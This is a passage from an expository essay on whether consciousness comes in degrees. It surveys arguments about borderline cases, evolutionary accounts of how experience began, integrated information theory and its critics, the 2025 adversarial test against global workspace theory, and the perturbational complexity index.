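The defender could answer that consciousness switches on sharply while almost nothing else changes. It would then make hardly any difference to what an animal does, and the usual behavioural and neural evidence could not detect its arrival. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, give biologists a further reason to dislike this answer, which is that natural selection acts only on the outward effects of cognition and "is blind to any posited inert inner contents". They are arguing against the idea of a zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. Their point applies equally to consciousness that appears without outward effects, because selection could not have favoured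 the animals that had it.

This doesn't rule out such a switch. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, and its colour need not have helped anyone's ancestors survive. Experience could be a similar side effect. But anyone who says so has to reject the popular idea, which Irwin shares, that consciousness evolved because it helps animals use information.

Schwitzgebel is arguing against a very strong claim, that borderline cases of consciousness never occur. His argument is compatible with the view of some neuroscientists that people typically gain or lose consciousness suddenly. He also allows that the borderline cases among living animals might include only jellyfish and their relatives, or might extend up to lizards. There might even be none alive today, if the borderline period lasted a few thousand generations in the distant past and every living species is now either clearly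 conscious or clearly not.

### A pennysworth of consciousness

A sharp line can involve only a small change. A person can have a lot of money or a little, but owning a single penny is different from owning nothing. On the Luminous Penny View, consciousness works the same way. Schwitzgebel asks readers to picture the visual field shrinking to a tiny grey dot and then disappearing, a small change that still takes them from some experience to none.

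This view matters to the graded view because it combines degrees of consciousness with a definite zero. Lee's comparison with a bent wire has the same structure. Someone can therefore hold that a dog is more conscious than a snail without believing in borderline cases of consciousness.

Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which animal would have only a tiny amount of consciousness. Lizards have complex vision, so a conscious lizard would presumably see much more than a grey dot. Ants and snails have fairly rich senses too. Continuing the search among simpler creatures leads close to the view that everything is conscious, and David Chalmers followed similar reasoning as far as thermostats. The alternative is that some moderately complex animal senses a great deal but consciously experiences only a tiny part of it.

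He treats that alternative as too odd to accept, which is the weakest part of his case. Blindsight suggests that even people can sense something without feeling it. It would be surprising if a lizard had elaborate vision without feeling any of it, yet felt a faint ache when injured. Still, feeling had to begin somehow in evolution, and it is not absurd to think that it began as a single dull feeling in an otherwise unfeeling animal.

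### Imagining a half-conscious snail

Many philosophers reject borderline cases of consciousness because they cannot imagine one. They can imagine a garden snail that feels something, however faint, or one that feels nothing. When they try to imagine something in between, they imagine a snail with a dim or confused feeling, which is still a feeling.

Michael Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, turned this difficulty into an argument. He sets four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases in general and argues that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains it, a person who understands the word "bald" can picture a row of men with steadily less hair, with unclear cases in the middle. On this account, consciousness has no property that can vary as hair does in that example. Having a point of view doesn't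 qualify, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain structure doesn't qualify either, because materialists and dualists share the concept of consciousness but disagree about how brain structure relates to it.

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Jonathan Simon finds serious faults in this version and builds another. His principle is that every borderline case has some description that would show any sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a competent speaker who learns that a man is five feet ten can see why, in some settings, he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

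Simon then assumes that zombies, creatures physically identical to people that feel nothing, are conceivable, even if they could never exist. If so, a physical description alone can't show that a creature is a borderline case of feeling. According to Schwitzgebel's account of the argument, Simon thinks descriptions of experience can't show this either. He considers a person slowly falling asleep and a person listening to ever quieter sounds, and finds that each description is compatible with a definite cut-off. He concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

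Simon, a leading opponent of borderline cases of consciousness, denies that a statement such as "this snail is conscious" can be partly true. But he allows that experience may vary in intensity, as a lamp may be brighter or dimmer, so his view is compatible with degrees of consciousness.

Schwitzgebel admits he finds these arguments tempting but thinks they illegitimately demand that we imagine a borderline state from the inside. That would require imagining what it is like to be in the state, and there is nothing determinate that it is like. Trying harder only takes a person further from what she was trying to imagine. In an earlier blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only definitely bald people. It would be a mistake to conclude that the crowd contained no borderline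 bald people just because none appeared.

He thinks Antony and Simon have shown at most that people have an incomplete grasp of consciousness. People in 1500 might have supposed that lead shades into gold through a series of intermediate metals, but they would still have been talking about gold. A good theory might also make borderline cases easier to handle. If researchers knew that a workspace of one size was enough for consciousness and that a much smaller one was not, they could study workspaces of intermediate sizes without having to imagine what having one feels like.

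This defence succeeds because it explains why people would fail to imagine borderline cases even if such cases were common, but it provides no evidence that they exist. That evidence still has to come from materialism and the graded basis of consciousness, and Schwitzgebel concedes that someone sure enough that borderline experience is impossible could reject materialism instead.

Animals whose consciousness is uncertain are not clear examples of borderline consciousness either. In *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, Chin (2015) applies the term to octopuses, frogs and late-stage fetuses, but in the looser sense that people hesitate to classify them, which leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter. Most people expect scientists to find out whether an octopus feels anything, while nobody expects them to discover how few hairs make a man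 bald. Chin suspects that the expectation about octopuses may be partly mistaken, because researchers may find several overlapping properties that "conscious" could refer to, and different groups could then legitimately choose different ones.

### Tye's change of mind

The philosopher Michael Tye used to accept borderline cases of consciousness. One of his examples was a tone that fades into silence. In his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he withdraws the example, arguing that people can hear silence, so the listener has a definite experience throughout.

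*Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) describes the paradox that opens Tye's book. If consciousness is physical, it should have borderline cases, as practically everything physical does. Yet nobody can conceive of one, which Tye takes as initial evidence that consciousness has sharp boundaries.

Tye responds by dividing consciousness into two elements. One, which he writes as "consciousness*", is all or nothing and belongs to quarks and other fundamental particles. A quark isn't conscious, because it represents nothing. An animal is conscious when consciousness* passes from its particles to inner states that represent the world and stand ready to guide action. Tye thinks bees have such states and box jellyfish don't. The other element, representation, can be vague, so he allows borderline cases. In a comment under Schwitzgebel's post, Tye explained that these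 cases are really borderline with respect to what a creature is conscious of.

A review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the original problem returns. Tye accepts that it can be vague whether an animal's parts are arranged into states that stand ready to guide action. It would then be arbitrary for the sharp ingredient to pass to one borderline arrangement and not to the next, and Tye had rejected rival theories for this kind of arbitrariness. P.D. Magnus, another commenter on the post, imagined electrons without the ingredient gradually replacing those in his body. Replacing one or two would surely make no difference to whether he was conscious, but it is hard to say what would happen after 1,000, or after 10^23.

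According to the review, Tye should have considered more seriously the possibility that consciousness itself is vague. The review draws on Nagel's suggestion that to imagine an experience from the inside is to put oneself into a similar state. Someone who tried this with a borderline experience would at best be borderline successful, so her failure to find a clear example is to be expected. This solution seems to require far fewer assumptions than adding a new fundamental property of matter, which Tye's book shows a materialist may have to do to maintain that experience must have a sharp boundary.

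### From single cells to the Cambrian

Even if experience began gradually, we could not infer from that when it began or what it grew out of. Godfrey-Smith proposes a history of its origins, most of which he presents as how things could have happened.

He starts from ordinary human experience, which he describes as broad but with a focus. A woman on a long drive may be focused on tomorrow's plans, but the road, the shape of the seat, her mood and her hunger all contribute to how she feels. He supposes that broad experience came first, and that focused attention, working memory and the ability to report came later and reshaped it.

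The history begins with single cells. All known cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that help them survive, and some may combine several signals or retain traces of the past. Researchers call these abilities minimal cognition. Godfrey-Smith thinks they supply part of what goes into experience, including a thin sort of point of view, but he does not classify bacteria as conscious.

Animals then reinvented these abilities on a much larger scale using nervous systems. He assumes, provisionally, that the first nervous systems belonged to animals built roughly like today's corals and jellyfish, and that they mainly coordinated the movements of body parts. *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp, illustrates a simple arrangement. Four nerve nets spread through its body without overlapping, each with its own tasks, and its neurons produce their own rhythms as well as responding to stimuli.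 Jellyfish, many of which swim actively, have better senses and more integrated behaviour.

A bigger change came with bilateral animals, which have matching left and right sides. An animal's own movement changes what it senses, and it has to tell these changes apart from changes in the world. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, uses some of its circuitry to do this. Such an animal separates itself from everything else when it processes what it senses. Researchers have also found brain-wide patterns of activity that accompany ongoing behaviour in distantly related bilateral animals. If these animals inherited the patterns from a common ancestor, that ancestor lived before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

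In the Cambrian, animals began to hunt and flee from one another on a new scale, which favoured those with mobility and good senses, especially vision. The old brain-wide patterns for organising action now took in much more information about distant objects. An animal could respond to its whole situation at once, which Godfrey-Smith sees as something like the broad experience of the driver.

He acknowledges the account's weak points. He finds it hard not to think of such an animal as having experiences, but says that such intuitions don't count for much on their own. People tend to see anything active as alive and half-minded, so an account that stresses the constant activity of brains may seem to explain more than it does. The breadth of human experience could also be a late development, since some quite complex animals keep their sensory streams rather separate. The history is therefore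 incomplete as an explanation of feeling, but it does show that a materialist can describe a gradual origin in some detail without claiming that experience began suddenly.

### Early or late

Even if experience evolved gradually, that doesn't establish when it began. Godfrey-Smith puts its origin deep in the history of animals, but he points out that a gradualist could equally well put it late. If experience requires working memory, a global workspace or features of the cerebral cortex, it could have developed gradually and still exist only in vertebrates, only in mammals, or in an even smaller group.

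There is some evidence for both an early and a late origin of consciousness. Experiments suggest that people sense and process a great deal without feeling anything, so experience may require more than the basic equipment an animal needs to behave, which favours a late origin. But animals without a cortex show behavioural signs of pain and stress, and theories based on human brains may describe only the vertebrate way of producing experience when there are others.

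An early date also doesn't mean that many simple organisms are conscious. Godfrey-Smith compares this with height, since saying that height comes in degrees doesn't make many more people tall. A sponge or a plant may have some of the ingredients of experience without having experience.

### A blurred beginning without a scale

Even if the argument from gradual evolution is sound, it shows only that experience had no sharp beginning, not that the degree of consciousness rises with neural complexity.

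A property can have borderline cases without coming in degrees, as the case of life suggests. Schwitzgebel's example is vehicles. A piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle, but cars, bicycles and buses are all clearly vehicles, and a bus is no more of a vehicle than a bicycle. He suggests that consciousness may be similar, with all the familiar cases equally far from the border. Consciousness would then have begun with borderline cases, followed by hundreds of millions of years in which no conscious animal was more conscious than any other. He also considers whether conscious states differ in degree, for instance in vividness, but prefers not to rest his argument on that possibility.

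Gradual descent also connects each animal to its ancestors, not to its cousins. Bees and frogs descend from the same distant ancestor through two long series of small steps. That the steps were small doesn't show whether the bee or the frog ended up more conscious, or whether the comparison makes sense. Irwin himself thinks consciousness evolved independently several times, in which case it may have several different bases in the brain.

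Irwin notes that brain evolution does not always run from simple to complex or from small to large. A lineage whose brains gradually shrank would fit the argument's premises as well as one whose brains grew. Irwin's claim that awareness grew along with brains therefore needs evidence from brains and behaviour.

Godfrey-Smith rejects an overall scale of experience. Biological complexity has many dimensions, including body form, genetics and life cycle, so there is no most complex organism. He thinks experience is similar. Each organism has its own collection of features relevant to experience, and these do not add up to a single score or a ranking that puts flowering plants between sponges and anemones. He contrasts his account with integrated information theory, which measures experience by a single quantity and implies that even some everyday artefacts have a small amount of it.

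## Theories that treat consciousness as a measurable quantity

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, treats consciousness as a single quantity, Φ (phi). Φ measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its separate parts. If the theory is right, consciousness comes in degrees, and ranking species by it would be much easier, because anyone who knew the Φ of a crow and of a cat would know which was more conscious.

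### From experience to Φ

Most theories start from the brain and ask how it could produce experience. Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to have it. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: Here, There and Everywhere?*, list five properties, which they call axioms, that they take every experience to have:

- Intrinsic existence: an experience exists for whoever has it and needs no outside observer.
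- Composition: it has structure. A person looking at a desk can pick out a book, a blue colour and a blue book.
- Information: it is specific. Sitting in total darkness differs from every other scene the person could have been looking at.
- Integration: it is one whole. Someone who sees "HONEYMOON" on a page does not have one experience of "HONEY" and another of "MOON".
- Exclusion: it has definite limits. A woman looking at her bookcase is not also having a smaller experience that leaves out the colours, or a larger one that includes her blood pressure.

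The current version of integrated information theory has six axioms, because it separates the claim that experience exists from the claim that it exists for itself. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider the exclusion axiom a reasonable assumption, but not one that is obvious from introspection.

Each axiom has a matching requirement for physical systems. For example, since experience exists for itself, the system must be able to affect its own states. Since experience is one whole, no part of the system may be causally independent of the rest. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved these are the only requirements one could draw from the axioms.

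To calculate Φ, a theorist takes a set of elements, such as neurons or logic gates, and works out how much information their current state provides about the set's previous and next states. She then imagines cutting the set into parts that no longer affect one another, and works out how much of this information is lost. She repeats this for every possible cut, and Φ is the smallest loss. If some cut loses nothing, Φ is zero, because the set is really several separate things.

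Many overlapping sets of neurons in one brain will pass this test, and the exclusion requirement selects the set with the highest score. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair has some Φ, but each brain has far more. The theory therefore implies that each person has a separate experience and that the pair has no shared one.

### Two units that copy each other

Early versions of the theory used a simpler measure that anyone can check by hand. Tononi described integrated information as the information a system generates "above and beyond the information generated by its parts" (quoted in Michael Cerullo, *The Problem with Phi*, 2015).

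In a simple example, two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and at every tick of a clock each takes on the state the other just had. The pair has four possible states, all equally likely at the start. The current state of both units shows exactly which state came before, which amounts to 2 bits of information because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one of four possibilities. The current state of A alone shows nothing about A's own previous state, since A copied B, and the same is true of B. The whole carries 2 bits about its own past and the parts carry 0 about theirs, so 2 bits are integrated.

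If each unit instead copies its own previous state, the pair still carries 2 bits about its past, but A alone carries 1 bit about A's past and B alone carries 1 bit about B's. The parts account for both bits, so no information is integrated. Adding more such units doesn't change this.

Suppose a million units stand in a circle and each copies its left-hand neighbour. If a theorist cuts the circle into two arcs, each arc's present state determines all of its previous state except one bit, which a unit in the other arc copied. The whole ring is therefore no more integrated than the original pair.

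| System | Bits in the whole | Bits in the parts, after the least damaging cut | Bits integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units that copy each other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two units that each copy themselves | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A million units that each copy themselves | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A million units in a ring | 1,000,000 | 999,998 | 2 |

Integration depends on a system's organisation, not its size. The cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet it seems to contribute little to experience. Proponents explain this by its structure of small modules that work largely independently.

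The current theory defines Φ differently, so the figure of 2 bits no longer applies. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) introduces a new measure of information and assesses causal relations explicitly. Φ is now calculated by adding up the integrated information that many overlapping sets of elements contribute within the system, rather than by subtracting the parts from the whole.

### Bees, bacteria and photodiodes

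Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude that consciousness is graded and common among living things, and that some very simple systems have a little of it. They expect Φ to rise with the number of neurons and the richness of their connections, all else being equal, though they warn that more neurons alone don't guarantee this. Koch goes further in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, where he sees no threshold at which experience begins. A bee's brain is small, but its neurons form dense feedback loops, so he thinks bees probably have experiences. He suspects that even a bacterium has "a tiny glow of experience", because its millions of proteins interact so intricately.

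Tononi and Koch argue that even a light sensor connected to a single memory element would have a minimal experience. They compare this with matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat although everyone would call it cold. Similarly, the brain of a person in dreamless sleep may keep a small Φ that she could never report.

Integrated information theory comes as close as any major theory to the graded view, but it does not confine consciousness to nervous systems, and it gives a score of zero to any network in which signals travel only one way, however complicated. Tononi and Koch point out that a one-way network with enough units could match a looped network's behaviour over a limited time. If so, clever behaviour does not guarantee any consciousness.

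The theory's account of silent neurons also fits poorly with the claim that consciousness is something a brain does. An inactive neuron that could fire still contributes to experience, because its silence, like its firing, constrains the system's possible past and future states, whereas a neuron disabled by a drug contributes nothing. Tononi and Koch therefore predict that a nearly silent cortex could support experience, perhaps in some forms of meditation.

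Treating consciousness as a graded quantity does not rule out sudden changes. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if a surgeon could weaken these fibres gradually, at some point a minute further change would split one conscious mind into two.

In the theory, experience has no function of its own, but Tononi and Koch offer a reason why evolution would favour a high Φ. They cite simulations in which simple digital creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to navigate mazes. The better adapted a creature was, the more integrated its artificial brain. A looped network can fit more functions into a limited number of elements than a one-way network can. The simulations support a link between integration and fitness, but they don't test the disputed claim that integration brings feeling with it.

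### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the best-known objection to the theory in 2014. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* argues that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but can't be sufficient. Aaronson describes a machine that only evaluates a polynomial at a long list of points, a calculation that helps CD and DVD players correct errors. Every group of outputs depends as heavily as possible on every group of inputs, so any cut through the machine would disrupt it greatly. He calculates that with about 10^14 inputs, the machine's Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain.

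Tononi accepted the result and replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate is a simple component that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.) A line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, because cutting it breaks only one connection. Cutting a square grid of a million gates down the middle breaks about a thousand. Aaronson explains in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that a grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. It therefore has no upper limit, and a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human being.

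Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as it did with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also asked readers to imagine staring at a blank screen. Even in this seemingly empty experience, every spot on the screen appears to the left or right of others, and near to them or far from them. He thinks something physical has to account for these relations, and that a grid is well suited to doing so.

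Aaronson answered that a thermometer is broken if it shows boiling water as colder than ice, because "heat" means whatever boiling water has more of. In the same way, he argued, a theory of consciousness must agree with the clearest cases, and a grid of gates is clearly unconscious. He added that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, yet under the theory a line of gates has almost no consciousness. He also accused Tononi of a double standard for counting the cerebellum's supposed lack of consciousness as a success for the theory but not the grid as a failure.

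The thermometer argument is not decisive, because scientists are sometimes right to overrule common judgement, as biologists were when people thought whales were clearly fish. But biologists had plenty of independent evidence about whales, whereas the evidence for a theory of consciousness comes largely from cases in which people already agree who is conscious. The charge of a double standard is therefore hard to answer, since common judgement should count against the theory if it is reliable enough to confirm it.

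Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence. They suggest describing consciousness by several measures, including the average Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid would score high only on average Φ. It never changes state, so the contents of its experience never change, and the theory links a plain grid to the experience of empty space.

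This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, though a grid with changing inputs would not stay frozen. It also weakens the graded view considerably. If a high Φ need not mean more consciousness, the theory no longer supplies a single scale, and someone again has to decide how to weigh several scores.

### A number nobody can compute

Even if a single scale existed, nobody could yet place an animal on it. There are about 10^90 ways to divide even the roughly 300 neurons of *C. elegans* into two groups, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The current theory also requires considering divisions into more than two groups, and repeating the work for larger and smaller elements and for longer and shorter time steps.

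The formula for Φ requires the probability of each possible next state, given only the present one. In the usual models of brain activity, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no definite answer, and faster computers would not change that. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is undefined for brains. Published values come from simplified model networks, and Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system.

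Researchers use substitutes for Φ instead, such as the perturbational complexity index, which measures how hard it is to compress the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues object to calling these approximations, because no formula connects them to Φ. Physicists can calculate the error when they use Newton's theory of gravity to approximate Einstein's, but the substitutes for Φ are only proxies, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living. In simple models, the same change can raise some of them and lower others.

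Koch therefore judges from the bee's wiring that its Φ must be high. He may be right, but no calculation supports ranking bees, frogs and people by Φ.

### Ten times as conscious

The theory implies that a grid with ten times a person's Φ has ten times as much consciousness. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015), Adam Pautz, a philosopher at Brown University, says his worry is that he doesn't know what this means, not that it is absurd.

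Saying that the grid is ten times as conscious can't mean that it has ten times as many experiences, or that its experiences are ten times as intense. It also can't mean that they convey more information, since even seeing a blank wall rules out infinitely many possibilities, or that the grid makes more use of them, since it makes no use of anything. Pautz adds that one tone can sound twice as loud as another, and he can't find anything in the theory that doubles when this happens.

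Barrett and colleagues suggest that average Φ could give a precise meaning to the intensity of consciousness. But defining a quantity does not show that anyone feels it. Before thermometers existed, people could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice, and the temperature scale had to match those judgments. People have no comparable agreement about amounts of consciousness. Lee's comparison with a bent wire has the same problem.

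Cerullo mainly criticises the evidence for integrated information theory. He invents a deliberately trivial rival theory in which consciousness is the amount of information that travels round in loops, which he calls Omicron. Like integrated information theory, the rival implies that cutting the fibres between the brain's halves produces two minds and that the cerebellum has none, so those results give no special support to Φ. Cerullo seems right, though integrated information theory also makes predictions that his rival doesn't, as the experiment published in 2025 showed.

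Cerullo also argues from a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace a woman's neurons one at a time. A one-way computer program handles their signals so that she behaves exactly as before. Her Φ would drop to zero, so her experience would have to fade or vanish without her ever being able to mention it, which Cerullo finds unbelievable. Tononi and Koch have already accepted that a perfect imitation of a person could feel nothing, so the argument will persuade only those who think that performing the right functions is enough for experience.

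Cerullo concludes that Φ measures "protoconsciousness" at most, a raw ingredient of experience. Jonkisz (2015), in *Consciousness: Individuated Information in Action*, also wants to avoid counting photodiodes as conscious. He agrees that consciousness is graded and that conscious states integrate information, but he limits it to systems whose information has an evolutionary and social history and is private to them. This matches ordinary judgement much better, but it means that consciousness can't be inferred from a system's causal structure alone.

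### A broadcast that catches or fails

Global workspace theory, which Carruthers uses in his argument about animals, leads to a different kind of gradation. Many specialised brain systems, such as those that analyse colour or the sounds of speech, work side by side without consciousness. When attention strengthens one piece of information enough, long-range connections between frontal, parietal and other regions broadcast it across the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, who developed the leading version of the theory, call this sudden spread ignition.

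Ignition has a threshold because the regions involved send signals back to one another. A weak signal fades before this feedback can sustain it, but the feedback amplifies a slightly stronger signal until it abruptly fills the workspace. Because of this threshold, Carruthers treats the human broadcast as all or nothing. Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the frontal and parietal activity reflects consciousness itself or only attention and the effort of reporting.

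The threshold applies to what enters a workspace. Whether an animal has a workspace at all is a separate question, and the answer may be a matter of degree across species, as Carruthers's examples of the monkey and the crow suggest. Species could differ in how closely their brains resemble a full workspace, even if entry into a workspace is all-or-nothing.

Global workspace theory does not yield an amount of consciousness. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* reports that Bayne and Carter regard both this theory and integrated information theory as committed to a single dimension. That is a fair description of integrated information theory, but a workspace can vary in how many systems it reaches, how long it holds information and how flexibly it guides action, and global workspace theory gives no rule for combining these. It is also unclear why connecting one more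 system would make an animal feel more.

### The 2025 test

The two theories also disagree about where in the brain consciousness arises. Supporters of integrated information theory expect the highest Φ towards the back of the cortex, while workspace theorists give the prefrontal cortex, at the front, a central role. Researchers from both camps, including Tononi, Koch and Dehaene, worked with neutral colleagues to design a test that could count against either theory. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and *Nature* published the results in 2025.

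Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, studied 256 people. They used functional MRI on 120 of them, magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, on 102, and electrodes inside the skull on 34 epilepsy patients. Everyone watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which appeared from different angles for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond only to a few particular images, so the researchers could study brain activity when people saw the others without responding.

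They first tried to tell from brain activity what a person was seeing. Using electrode recordings, they could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. Activity at the back of the cortex also revealed which way a face was pointing, but prefrontal activity did not, apart from a faint magnetic signal that may have leaked from elsewhere. This is awkward for workspace theory, since people plainly saw which way the faces pointed. As Tononi's side had predicted, adding prefrontal data to data from the back never improved accuracy.

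The timing results were worse for the workspace theory. Its supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, because both events change what a person experiences. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but none recorded both. Supporters of Tononi's theory had predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasted as long as the image, and 25 of the 657 electrodes there recorded it. That was enough for the prediction to pass, although information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

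Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchrony between the earliest visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects, but the team found only brief synchrony, mostly at the wrong frequencies. This failure is not conclusive, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theory also failed on the measure the team had chosen in advance, but an additional analysis found brief links with the prefrontal cortex at the predicted time.

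Ferrante and colleagues declined to name either theory the winner. The experiment matters less for the graded view than its fame suggests, because all the participants were awake and saw the images clearly. It therefore compared different contents of consciousness, not different degrees of it, and it did not measure Φ. The results lower confidence in both theories' claims about where consciousness arises in the brain, but they do not show whether consciousness is a quantity.

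*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. Workspace supporters have published their own interpretation of the results, and other scientists can now examine the magnetic recordings through *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test planned in mice and non-human primates. Animal studies could record from single neurons, which the human experiment did not do, and could show whether the proposed mechanisms exist in other species.

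### The charge of pseudoscience

Early results from the human test became public in June 2023, and some press reports treated integrated information theory as the front-runner. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They complained that experiments had tested only side claims that other theories share, and that the theory's core remained untestable. They also worried about its influence on ethical questions such as the care of coma patients. Critics writing as IIT-Concerned restated the case in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues replied. Barrett and colleagues say critics often object that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists essentially everywhere. They think many such criticisms rest on misunderstandings.

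The label seems too harsh, because Tononi agreed in advance on which results would seriously challenge his theory, and one of his main predictions then failed. The critics have a stronger case about the theory's core. Ferrante and colleagues themselves say that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that supporters could change their minds about the brain regions while keeping the core. Workspace theory also has this problem, but it is worse for integrated information theory because its central quantity is undefined for brains.

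Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the theory from a weak one. The strong version identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere in the universe, including in grids and bacteria. The weak version is only the claim that integration and variety in brain activity help explain why consciousness comes and goes in particular experiments. Existing results fit both versions. The weak version doesn't require calculating Φ, but it can't be used to determine whether a dog is more conscious than a fish.

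## Experiments on human brains and human experience

Nobody can compute Φ for a real brain, but researchers can measure how complex a person's brain activity is and compare it with what the person reports experiencing. Humans suit this work because they can describe a dream or say that they remember nothing. Most of the experiments compare different states of the same brain, so they provide evidence about the complexity of its activity, not its size or layout.

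### Measuring the brain's echo

The best-tested measure is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced with colleagues in Milan, Liège and Wisconsin. A researcher knocks on the brain, so to speak, and measures how complicated the echo is. There are five steps:

1. The researcher holds a coil against the scalp and sends a magnetic pulse lasting a fraction of a millisecond. The pulse makes a current flow in the cortex underneath.
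2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researcher repeats this 150 times or more and averages the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response arose. It gives each location, at each moment, a 1 if the location was significantly active and a 0 if it was not. This produces a grid of digits, with places down the side and times along the top.
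4. A compression method measures how little the grid repeats itself.
5. The researcher divides the result by the value expected from a random grid of the same size with the same share of ones.

The compression method comes from the computer scientists Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, who published it in 1976. It reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase runs on until it is no longer a copy of something that began earlier in the string, and the number of phrases is the string's complexity. Two strings of 16 digits give very different results:

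| String | Phrases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

After its first two digits, the first string only repeats itself, so the method takes the remaining 14 digits as one phrase. The second string keeps producing new combinations. (Its last phrase, 101, did occur earlier, but the string ends there and the method counts what is left.)

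The fifth step is needed because a longer string has more phrases just by being longer. If the grid has L digits and the method finds C phrases, then

PCI = C × log₂(L) ÷ (L × H)

where H is 1 if half the digits are ones and falls towards 0 as either digit becomes rare. Suppose a grid covers 1,000 locations at 100 moments and 10% of its digits are ones. H is then about 0.47, and a random grid of this kind would have roughly 2,800 phrases. If the real grid has 1,400, its PCI is 0.5.

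A high count means only that a string rarely repeats itself. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) shows that a short, fixed procedure can produce strings with the highest possible count, so these strings need not be random. Pure noise also scores very high, so it matters that PCI averages over many pulses and keeps only the activity that the pulse caused.

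A brain can get a low PCI in two ways. The response may stay near the coil and die out, leaving a grid that is mostly zeros. Or it may spread everywhere in the same form, leaving a grid that is full but repetitive. Casali illustrates both with one volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a chain of activity that moved between distant areas, and PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, and PCI was 0.21. A much stronger pulse then set off a large wave across much of the cortex, but PCI rose only to 0.23 because many regions were doing the same thing at once.

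This is partly because cortical neurons alternate between firing and silence in deep sleep. A pulse tends to push them into silence, which stops the chain of reactions before it can develop. The same alternation occurs under several anaesthetics and in many unresponsive patients.

### What Casali found

The first trial of PCI used 208 recording sessions from 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients who had survived a coma.

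| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking | 1 | 0.46 |
| Falling asleep | 1 | 0.39 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in: aware, but able to communicate only with the eyes | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
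| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative: awake, with no sign of awareness | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

Every unconscious volunteer scored lower than every awake one, although sleep and the three drugs work in different ways. The locked-in patients scored like healthy people even though they could barely move, so PCI does not track the ability to move. It does not track wakefulness either, because the vegetative patients had their eyes open but scored like people under anaesthesia.

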